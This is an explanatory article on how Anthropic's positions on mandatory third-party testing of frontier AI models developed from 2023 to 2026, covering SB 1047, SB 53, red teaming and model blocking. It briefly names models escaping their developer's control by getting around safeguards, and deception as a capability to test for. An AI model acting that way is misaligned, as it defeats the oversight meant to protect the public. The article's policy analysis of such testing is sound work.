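# Anthropic and mandatory third-party testing of AI models: what it asked for, what it opposed, and what it did

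## What is third-party testing, and what would make it mandatory?

Third-party testing of an AI model is testing or assessment by an organization other than its developer, such as a government agency, a university, a nonprofit or a private firm. In the United States it has mostly been voluntary, so developers have usually decided whether to let outsiders test their models and what to show them. Since 2023 Anthropic has argued that the law should eventually require third-party testing for the most powerful models.

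Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has bound itself to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Its stock was trading publicly by 30 November 2026. On that date Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that the stock rose sharply on the day Dario Amodei, the company's co-founder and chief executive, circulated an essay in favour of federal AI rules. Anthropic campaigns for these laws and is one of the few companies that would have to obey them.

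A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually go by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and industry rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives estimates for May 2026 of three models above the California threshold and about fifteen between the two. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, chose the lower threshold and added a minimum for revenue or research spending, which excludes small developers.

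The tests look for a few catastrophic risks. A model might give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks, or escape its developer's control, which means acting against the developer's intentions and getting around the measures meant to stop it. Anthropic's 2026 list also includes automated research, which the company says could speed up the other dangers. American state laws reserve "catastrophic" for very large harms, typically 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The cyber risk became concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which CSIS says had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

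### Testing, review and audit

People use "third-party testing" to refer to several activities that answer different questions. For example, a company that has just trained a model may need to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The company's own staff test a model first. They set it relevant tasks and judge the results against the company's safety framework, its written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is voluntary and had reached its ninth version by July 2026. Anthropic has long conceded that such testing is not enough. The reason given in its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) is that such testing "relies on self-governance decisions made by single, private sector actors".

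In third-party testing, people who did not build the model test it, and they may think of other ways to question it. Much of this work is red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to see what harm they can get from it. Anthropic has hired a private firm, Gryphon Scientific, to build tests and evaluations, and it has a voluntary agreement with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing before release. Some of the knowledge a tester needs about weapons is classified, so only certain governments can judge whether a model's answers on the subject are good enough to be dangerous.

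An outsider can also review the developer's risk assessment. The main document to review is the risk report, in which the developer periodically describes the catastrophic risks that its models pose with safeguards in place. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the redacted passages hide anything important. This can catch problems that a test would miss. For example, if a model knows a great deal about pathogens and the company argues that its filters keep that knowledge from users, another test of the model's knowledge would not show whether the company is right. But a reviewer who runs no tests depends on the developer's numbers.

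An audit, in the sense used here, checks whether a developer has followed a law or its own safety framework. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have relied on private auditors. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), one of Anthropic's remaining concerns about the amended bill was that it let a state agency set binding requirements for these auditors. Even if an auditor truthfully certifies that a company ran every test in its plan, the model may still be dangerous because the plan was poor.

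Even specialists use "evaluation" and "auditing" loosely. CSIS, discussing a single provision of SB 53, switches from a "third-party evaluator" to "third-party auditing" within a few lines. Two documents that Anthropic released together in June 2026 also differ on what the third party does. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Under the *Advanced AI Framework*, developers must run their own tests, while the independent evaluator examines the models, forms its own view of the risks and publishes a review of the risk report. The evaluator gets access to the models, but the framework doesn't list tests it must run.

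### What decides how much a mandate binds

A law requiring third-party testing could change very little. Its effect depends mostly on details such as who chooses the evaluator. If the developer chooses and pays, a lenient evaluator can expect more work than a harsh one. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests several remedies: government ratings of evaluators, random assignment of the best-rated ones in high-stakes cases, and a common industry fund to pay them. A government agency could also do the testing itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration does in Amodei's comparison with aircraft.

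The draft federal bill that Anthropic pitched to members of Congress in 2026 is less strict about how evaluators are paid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the confidential text, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. This rule would prohibit paying for a favorable result, but evaluators would still have a financial interest in being hired again.

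Access varies just as widely. At the low end, an evaluator uses the model through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send it requests. This shows how the model behaves for outside users but reveals little about models that the company runs only in-house. A version with its safeguards reduced or removed is more revealing, because it shows what a thief or a determined attacker might get. The 2026 framework would entitle the evaluator to the developer's most capable models, the unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to its questions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further and proposed that the law provide for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

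Testing requirements also differ in when the testing must happen. In its June 2023 comment to a US government agency, Anthropic (2023) asked that outsiders be required to red-team advanced models, attacking them to test them, before release. The 2026 framework ties the published outside review to risk reports, which developers would issue at least every six months. A new model could therefore be in public use for months before an outsider's review of it appeared, although the developer would have to publish its own test results at release. Checks before release cause more delay, and Anthropic warned in 2024 that tests which are hard to administer favour companies with greater resources.

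If only the developer learns of a finding, the developer decides whether it has any effect. Under the framework, evaluators could publish nearly anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them during the review. The draft bill would also require an evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

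The consequences of a bad finding matter most. They can range from embarrassment to fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. An order that stops a release or restricts a model in use is called model blocking. In June 2026, Anthropic set out these remedies as options for policymakers, along with possible limits on them, such as requiring the agency to go to court. The October draft was narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Imminence would be hard to establish, since a test usually shows what a model could do but seldom when someone will use it that way.

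Exemptions can also weaken a mandate. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that fills in the detail of the AI Act, commits signatories to outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe or they cannot find adequate experts. The second exemption could plausibly apply. When Anthropic proposed red-teaming in *Charting a path to AI accountability* in 2023, it warned that the people able to do the work were almost entirely inside private AI labs. Three years later, the company still held that no mature field of independent evaluators existed.

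### The legal tools

A disclosure duty requires a developer to tell the public or a regulator something, but does not set a standard the model must meet. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, but does not require them to use one. A law made up mainly of such duties is a transparency law.

Pre-harm enforcement is the power to penalise or restrain a developer for inadequate safety measures before any harm has happened. Under the amended SB 1047, the state's attorney general could have sought a court order against a developer before its model caused harm, a power that Anthropic (2024) called "a vector for overreach" in an August letter. Compulsory testing is a form of pre-harm enforcement if a bad result can stop a release. A person can therefore favour outside tests and still object to most of the powers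 that would enforce them.

Under liability law, victims could sue for damages if a developer failed to take reasonable care and its model then helped someone carry out an attack. The threat of being sued is supposed to make developers careful beforehand. Anthropic relied on this principle in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, which asked California to move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement to a deterrence model". Amodei later argued that liability alone cannot ensure safety and that regulation should be added to it, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

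Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 Congress considered, and then dropped, a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. Federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. CSIS found in June 2026 that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act left outside evaluation optional, while SB 315, which Illinois had recently approved, made it compulsory. The federal government had only a voluntary scheme for getting access to models before release. A weak federal testing law that overrode the Illinois one could leave the country with less outside scrutiny than before.

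Critics of the October draft also complained about preemption. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed within days to rewrite part of the text. In December, Amodei answered critics in a long post on X. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) published a translation of the post in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？*.

### Anthropic's positions by date

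| Date | Where | Position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Anthropic's comment to a US agency | External red teaming should be a precondition of releasing advanced AI systems. |
| March 2024 | Anthropic's post on testing | Some form of third-party testing will ultimately be a legal requirement for wide deployment. |
| July 2024 | Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 | Support if California amends the bill, replacing pre-harm enforcement with a deterrence model. |
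| August 2024 | Anthropic's letter on the amended SB 1047 | Cautious support, with remaining concerns about pre-harm enforcement. |
| September 2025 | SB 53, which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass | Support for a transparency law that leaves outside testing optional. |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* | Developers should have to engage an independent evaluator, and there should be a way to block or deter unsafe models. |
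| October 2026 | Draft federal bill, as reported by CNA | The government may block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of very large harm. |
| December 2026 | Amodei's post on X, in 凤凰网 | Support for mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and federal law mainly as a floor. |

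## What did Anthropic ask for in 2023 and 2024?

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how government should hold AI developers to account. Anthropic replied in June with its *AI Accountability Policy Comment*. Its most far-reaching request was for mandatory external red teaming before the release of an advanced system.

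Two months before its June comment, Anthropic had asked for much less. *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) called for an extra $15 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, because it is hard to manage what you can't measure. In the June comment, Anthropic still put measurement first but also asked for mandatory tests to follow.

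### The 2023 request

Under the plan in the comment, government would fund research into tests for dangerous capabilities such as deception and autonomy, use the results to set a risk threshold, and require developers to test every model against it. A developer could release a model below the threshold after a check that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment, notify regulators, and delay release until suitable safeguards were determined. This is model blocking, although Anthropic did not name the agency that would decide or mention a role for the courts.

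The company was also unsure whether the red teaming should be done by a central body such as NIST or by many separate researchers using an API. The choice matters because researchers can report what they find, but only an agency can withhold approval. Later in the same document, Anthropic called tests run with an ordinary customer's API access insufficient for highly capable models. A model can often do new and complex tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised data, so an auditor who can only send questions may miss an ability that a determined attacker could bring out. Giving auditors the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would solve this but make theft more likely. Anthropic's compromise was an interface that let auditors fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. It was building one for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that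 was testing its models.

Developers would also have to register large training runs with their home government before starting them. Anthropic suggested a cutoff of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure California used two years later in SB 53. The registration could include a safety plan and procedures for halting the run.

One of Anthropic's conditions was that good outside red teams exist before the testing requirement took effect. Anthropic also asked policymakers not to fix static standards, and to treat the search for hidden capabilities as joint research by auditors and labs "rather than a compliance exercise". These two requests are hard to reconcile with a threshold that stops releases. A regulator can revise a threshold often, but it has to be definite when a developer wants to release a model, and the developer has to comply with it.

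Amodei (2023) went further in July, telling a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that new models should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests during development and again before release. He suggested that legislation could require the tests for all models and allow developers to deploy only those that pass. He accepted that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and wrote that this might be necessary. In his spoken testimony, which appears in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he said models should have to pass before developers could release them "to the public at all".

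Anthropic considered testing urgent because of biological risks. It had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply the steps in causing biological harm that textbooks and Google do not cover. Models at the time could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two to three years, models without proper safeguards would supply all of them. On that timetable, a testing regime had to be working by 2025 or 2026.

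In September 2023 Anthropic made part of this a company rule by publishing its RSP. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not deploy it or train a more powerful one until specified safeguards were in place. That November, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Amodei hoped that governments would turn the best parts of them into "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes". Days later, *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (Anthropic, 2023) repeated the point and added that independent testing protocols would help smaller companies compete with large ones.

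Anthropic's tone was milder by December, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, submitted a statement to a Senate forum on catastrophic risk. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) described policies like the RSP as a test case for "potential downstream regulation" and did not ask for compulsory tests. The statement is short and mostly about research, so the omission proves little by itself.

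NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024 in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which cited Anthropic among the commenters who wanted mandatory audits or red teaming for general-purpose models. OpenAI had gone further by supporting licences for the most capable future models. Other commenters objected that licensing would protect established companies from new ones. The report recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems as needed, and for some of them before release. This was a version of what Anthropic had asked for, though Anthropic published a more cautious request that same month.

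### The March 2024 design

In its post of 25 March 2024, Anthropic explained why the RSP was not enough on its own. Outsiders have to take the company's word for its results, and a rival with no such policy is free to test nothing. It concluded that testing had to be broadly trusted and apply to everyone developing frontier systems, as safety testing does in food, medicine, cars and aerospace. Its reasons were also partly self-interested, since it expected a major accident to provoke hasty regulation, "both stifling and ineffective", and preferred to help design the rules beforehand.

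The proposed regime has two stages. Developers first run a fast, automated screen for a wide range of risks. If it finds a possible problem, a slower, more thorough test follows, probably with human experts who try to draw out the dangerous ability. Anthropic wanted the screen to err on the side of false positives so that fewer dangerous models would pass as safe, even though experts would then spend more time testing harmless ones.

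In an example with invented figures, the developer of a fictional model, Heron, screens it with 1,000 automatically marked questions in each of several subjects, including laboratory biology and hacking. If models able to give real help with a biological weapon usually score above 70% in biology, a screen meant to miss very few of them would set its threshold for further testing well below that, say at 50%. The threshold for hacking is also 50%. Heron scores 58% in biology and 20% in hacking, so it goes on to expert testing in biology only.

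For three weeks, virologists work alongside people skilled at getting answers out of language models. They use a copy of Heron that does not refuse requests, and they fine-tune it on biology papers. They give it the practical problems that usually defeat an amateur and compare its answers with what the amateur could find in a textbook. If Heron adds nothing, the alarm was false and the developer has lost three weeks. If Heron supplies a missing step, the developer has to change its plans. Anthropic said that it might, for example, remove the capability from the widely available version of such a model or restrict it to customers whose identity it had checked, and that it would make sure the relevant government agencies knew.

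Heron's hacking score is the more troubling one, because nobody looks at it again. Perhaps Heron only had to write answers in the test, but can break into computers when someone gives it tools to run code. Lowering the alarm level to 30% would not catch this, because a lower level helps when a test slightly underrates a model, not when it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic knew of this problem and argued in 2023 that one-off tests without fine-tuning miss what a model can do.

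The developer also runs the screen itself. Anthropic wanted third parties to "audit company testing procedures", so an outsider might check how Heron's developer ran it. But a model that passed the screen could reach the public without any outsider having tested it, which the mandatory red teaming Anthropic asked for in 2023 would have prevented.

Anthropic expected a mixture of outside organisations to do the testing. Private firms could build tests under contract, as one already had for Anthropic, or carry out legally required tests the way accounting firms audit a company's books. Universities could run their own testing programmes, some under government supervision. Governments would carry out some mandatory tests themselves, though Anthropic suspected there would be relatively few of these.

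National security, including bioweapons and cyberattacks, was the one area where Anthropic already saw a clear use for outside testing. Amodei had given the same subjects top priority in his testimony because the risks were near and severe. The post also mentions election integrity and harmful discrimination as matters that need oversight now, but Anthropic proposed no specific tests for them.

Anthropic wanted companies to complete practice runs, sometimes overseen by a third party, before any of this became law. The runs would show whether the tests worked, whether companies could feasibly run them and whether an outsider could validate the results. Anthropic promised to try having contractors and governments assess its own models, and to push for public funding for the agencies involved. Practice runs help guard against tests that are easy to run but measure safety badly, which would give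 people false reassurance. But Anthropic didn't say when the practice period would end or what result would end it, so a developer could support practice runs for years without ever accepting a mandate.

### Limits and gaps

Anthropic wrote that "ultimately some form of third-party testing will be a legal requirement" for deploying models widely. This was a forecast, whereas the 2023 comment was a request. Anthropic said the compulsory tests should be few and well scoped, and that legislators should add them only where it becomes clear that industry has poor incentives to govern itself and that the safety benefits outweigh the burden.

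The company called its general approach "minimal viable policy". It argued that starting with too little regulation is safer than starting with too much, because regulations burden both the government and developers and are hard to remove once passed. That is sensible for most products, because legislators can tighten a weak rule after the first accidents. The argument is weaker when the accident could be a biological attack, and Amodei's estimate of two to three years left little time to build on a minimal law.

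The 2024 post also omits much of what would make a mandate binding. Parts of government would oversee and validate the tests, but Anthropic did not say which body would make the final decision on a model. It offered no pass mark, and admitted that it was not obvious what standards would be appropriate. It also did not say what the law should require when a model fails. Suppose the experts conclude that Heron could help someone build a weapon, and its developer adds a filter that the experts consider too weak. Deployment would stop under the 2023 comment, but the 2024 post does not specify what would happen.

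A failure is harder to deal with in an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic believed that the vast majority of AI systems at the time, perhaps all, were safe to publish openly, but it was concerned about more capable models in the future. A company that keeps its weights private can add a filter or start checking customers when it discovers serious misuse, but a developer can't recall published weights, and users can fine-tune the safeguards away. Anthropic argued that a developer publishing weights would have to make the model itself resistant to misuse, even after fine-tuning, and conceded that this would be very costly. Heron might therefore be acceptable as a service but not as a download.

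That conclusion suits a company that mainly sells access to closed models, and Anthropic admitted it was "not an impartial actor here". It said it lacked the legitimacy to decide what open developers may release, and wanted trusted third parties to define a narrow set of serious misuses and test both open and closed models. It also acknowledged that a rich AI company could skew such rules in its own favor, which is what critics accuse Anthropic of doing. The conflict of interest remains, but the admission provides an argument for outside testing that doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

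### Did the request weaken?

| Question | Anthropic, June 2023 | Anthropic, March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders test before release? | Yes, once good red teams exist | "Ultimately", after practice runs | Deferred |
| Which models? | Evaluations for all, with stricter rules for dangerous capabilities | Only a narrow set that uses the most computing power | Narrowed |
| Who tests? | NIST or outside researchers | Private firms, universities and governments | More detail |
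| In what order? | During training, after it and before deployment | A developer's automated screen, then expert testing if needed | More detail, less certain outside testing |
| What access do testers get? | Enough to fine-tune the model | Not covered | Dropped |
| Must developers register large training runs? | Yes, with their home government | Not covered | Dropped |
| What counts as a pass? | A risk threshold, still to be developed | Standards, still to be developed | Unchanged |
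| What follows a failure? | Halt deployment and notify regulators | Examples of what Anthropic would do | Weakened |

In 2024, Anthropic asked for a later mandate and weaker consequences for failure, and gave more detail about how testing would work. The delay is smaller than the wording suggests, because the 2023 comment also included a waiting period. Some of the omissions may also mean little, because a reply to a long government questionnaire naturally covers more ground than a blog post. Anthropic may still have favoured registering training runs when it left this out of the post. The omission of a halt on deployment is harder to explain this way, because the post was about what a testing regime should contain.

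Anthropic's explanation was that nobody yet knew what would work and that only experiments could show it. It had given evidence for this in its 2023 comment, where it reported that outside auditors still relied heavily on the labs' own staff, who knew best how to get results from their models. But Anthropic already knew this when it asked for the mandate in June 2023.

In November 2024 Amodei sounded more impatient. "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," he told an AI safety summit in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). Miller (2024), in *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says*, reported that Amodei expected mandatory testing to be needed "in the next year or so", much sooner than "ultimately" had implied. He complained that nothing verified whether companies were following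 their own safety plans, though strictly that is a reason for audits rather than tests of models. He also wanted the requirements to stay flexible. The next year passed without a federal mandate. In June 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory testing again, according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

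## What did Anthropic object to in California's SB 1047?

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. The California Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In July, when the bill was in the Assembly, the lower house, Anthropic asked for extensive changes. It objected mainly to the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had happened. It raised no concern about the bill's outside audits until August, after legislators had given a state agency the power to write binding rules for those audits.

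### The bill in July 2024

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was a 2024 California bill. The 3 July version would have applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would also have counted as a developer, whatever the fine-tuning cost.

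The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that people could get elsewhere.

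Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The bill did not define this standard, except to say that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The developer also had to specify, before training began, which tests and results would provide that assurance, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

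The developer would have run these tests itself. The tests had to be repeatable by outsiders, but the developer did not have to let any outsider repeat them. On this point, the bill required less than Anthropic had proposed in its 2023 comment.

From 1 January 2028, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with these duties, report any breaches and assess its internal controls. An earlier draft was stricter. It would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model, so an auditor could have held up a release by withholding the certificate. Legislators struck out that requirement on 3 July. The new wording required a yearly report, which a developer did not need in order to release a model.

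A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the protocols and audit reports. It would also have received an annual certification of compliance, which a senior executive would have had to sign under penalty of perjury. The division could have issued safety standards and guidance, which developers would have had to "consider", and advised the attorney general on possible violations.

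The attorney general could sue a developer for breaking any of the rules, whether or not the breach had hurt anyone. From 2026, fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, the maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million. But a judge could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or if it posed an imminent risk to public safety.

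### Anthropic's three groups of objections

On 23 July Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's head of state and local policy, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all its proposed changes. If they made only some, Anthropic might or might not support the amended bill.

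Anthropic accepted the bill's purpose. It did not believe that private companies had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and it agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that developers should have safety protocols, be honest about them and have a reason to make them work. It did not object to the burden of safety protocols, because it had applied its own RSP to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

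Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. The state could seek large fines from a developer whose protocol fell short of "reasonable assurance", although nobody yet knew which measures worked. Anthropic pointed out that its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting and refining its Responsible Scaling Policy, yet the company still found many ambiguities during the first product launch under it. It thought state officials could easily be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and the law would then make developers spend effort on the wrong measures.

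This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but the bill mostly let developers choose their own tests and safeguards to meet a general standard. The argument applies better to the Frontier Model Division's guidance. Because "reasonable assurance" was so vague, courts and developers would probably have used the guidance to interpret it. A developer who considered the guidance and rejected it would have complied with the bill's text but still had reason to fear a lawsuit.

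Anthropic also objected to the division itself, and to new powers for the attorney general and the labor commissioner. It complained that the officials would have a broad but vague mandate in a fast-moving field and no firsthand experience of building frontier models. It said "many stakeholders" reasonably worried that the division might harm startups and independent developers as well as large companies, depending on the division's opinions or political agenda.

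The remaining objections were to provisions that did little to reduce catastrophic risk. For example, the bill would have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, and cloud companies to collect information about customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Anthropic said the customer checks duplicated federal requirements. It blamed provisions like these for much of the opposition to the bill.

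### The deterrence model

Under Anthropic's alternative, companies developing models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could only make sure that companies published their protocols and did not misrepresent how well they followed them. If a weakness in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

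Sharing liability for another person's crime is unusual, and Anthropic explained it by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. It said courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. After a disaster, a court could compare the developers' published protocols, which would show what each company considered reasonable.

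Anthropic expected this plan to leave room for experiments, make a new agency unnecessary, and appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". That phrase leaves out the public, who would also be in danger if the sceptics were wrong.

The detailed amendments would have allowed enforcement before harm if a company failed to develop, publish or implement a protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. The last case goes beyond the letter's earlier summary, which limited such enforcement to honesty and transparency. It is also the only case in which the state could have acted before harm against a dangerous model whose developer had followed its own plan and told the truth about it.

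The fictional model Heron shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose its developer spent $150 million on computing power to train it and releases it in 2026, even though the experts consider its filter against help with biological weapons too weak. Under the July bill, the attorney general could sue immediately for up to $15 million, arguing that the developer's protocol did not provide reasonable assurance. Because Heron has not yet harmed anyone, the attorney general would have to prove an imminent risk to get it withdrawn.

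Under Anthropic's plan, the developer would owe nothing at this stage if it had published its protocol, followed it and described it truthfully. The state could step in only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic, and imminence is hard to prove. If an attacker later got past the filter and killed many people, a court would count the poor protocol against the developer.

### What the letter asked for on outside checks

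Anthropic did not mention the audit clause in its July letter. It had promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested, so in principle it was willing to support a law that required audits from 2028. But those changes would probably have made the audits less useful. If each company decided what went into its protocol, an auditor could check whether the company had followed the protocol but would have little legal basis for calling it inadequate.

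Anthropic also did not ask legislators to add mandatory third-party testing, which was consistent with its view in March that practice runs should come first. SB 1047 could have started those runs, for example by requiring developers to let third parties try out the tests without making a release depend on the results, but Anthropic did not suggest using the bill this way.

One of Anthropic's two minor requests that affected outside testers was to remove what it called a potential "catch-22", wording that could be read as preventing external testing of a model before the model had been tested. Anthropic did not identify the clause. It may have meant the rule that a developer must assess a model and add safeguards before using it or making it available, since giving a model to an outside tester might count as making it available. Fixing the wording would have made voluntary outside testing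 legally safer.

Anthropic also asked legislators to lower their expectations of "completely precise and independently reproducible testing procedures". It said that training can take several months and that a developer cannot list every test in full detail before training starts. That is a sound objection to the timing, and legislators could meet it by having developers record their tests later. But the request would have made outside checks harder, because an outsider who can't repeat a test has to trust the developer's account of the result.

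Anthropic also requested several changes that would have given developers more time or protected their property. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and Anthropic asked for 15 days because a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. But the bill's definition of an incident included the theft or escape of a model's weights, and two weeks is a long time for the authorities not to know about that. Legislators later accepted the longer period in SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives 15 days as that bill's ordinary deadline, although the committee proposed 24 hours for incidents that posed an imminent threat.

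Anthropic also wanted to replace court-ordered deletion of a model's weights with "full securing", in which the developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and store those under high security. Deletion could destroy a model that had taken enormous time and money to create, whereas a secured copy would let the developer restore it if the court had been mistaken. However, the dangerous model would still exist, and someone could steal it.

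### What legislators changed in August

Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August, as it left Wicks's committee, relying partly on Anthropic's input, according to Campus Technology. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, attributed the changes more generally to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Startups and larger companies had also complained about the pricing rules, for example, so the adoption of a change Anthropic had requested does not prove that its request was the reason.

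The July requests compare as follows with the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which both houses passed.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Fines for breaking the safety rules require harm or an imminent risk, but injunctions do not | Partly granted |
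| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Protocols must still meet legal requirements, but the standard is "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" | Partly granted |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging whether a developer took reasonable care | A court considers this and three related factors | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No division, but the Government Operations Agency takes over several of its duties under a nine-member board | Partly granted |
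| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | No pricing rules | Granted |
| Remove the checks on cloud customers | The checks remain | Refused |
| Remove references to perjury | Executives sign a statement of compliance without the penalty of perjury | Granted |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Developers record specific tests before release instead of before training, still in enough detail for others to repeat them | Partly granted |
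| Remove the possible obstacle to external testing | The duties before use or release do not apply to use solely for "reasonable evaluation" of the model | Apparently granted |
| Secure a model's weights instead of deleting them | No mention of either remedy | Partly granted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | Developers publish a redacted protocol, and the attorney general can ask for the full one | Largely granted |
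| Allow 15 days for incident reports | 72 hours | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Protection still covers warnings about a dangerous model whose developer has broken no law | Refused |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors' staff keep their protection but can use the developer's reporting process | Mostly refused |
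| Cover fine-tuned models only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | Partly granted |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations and drop the catch-all harm | The catch-all remains, with an exemption only where the duties strictly conflict with a federal contract | Mostly refused |

The most important change limited fines to violations of the safety rules that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Heron's developer could no longer expect a $15 million fine just for using a weak filter. The change came close to what Anthropic wanted, although the bill did not require the harm to be catastrophic.

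The change to injunctions went in the opposite direction. Under the July version of the bill, a judge could restrict a model only after harm had occurred or when a risk was imminent. The August amendments removed that condition, along with the explicit references to shutdown and deletion. Calvin said this brought the bill into line with existing California law, under which courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If Calvin is right, the practical difference may have been small, since a model that can help kill thousands of people threatens irreparable injury. But the attorney general would no longer have had to show that the danger was imminent, which could decide a case like Heron's, where the danger is serious but nobody knows when the harm would occur.

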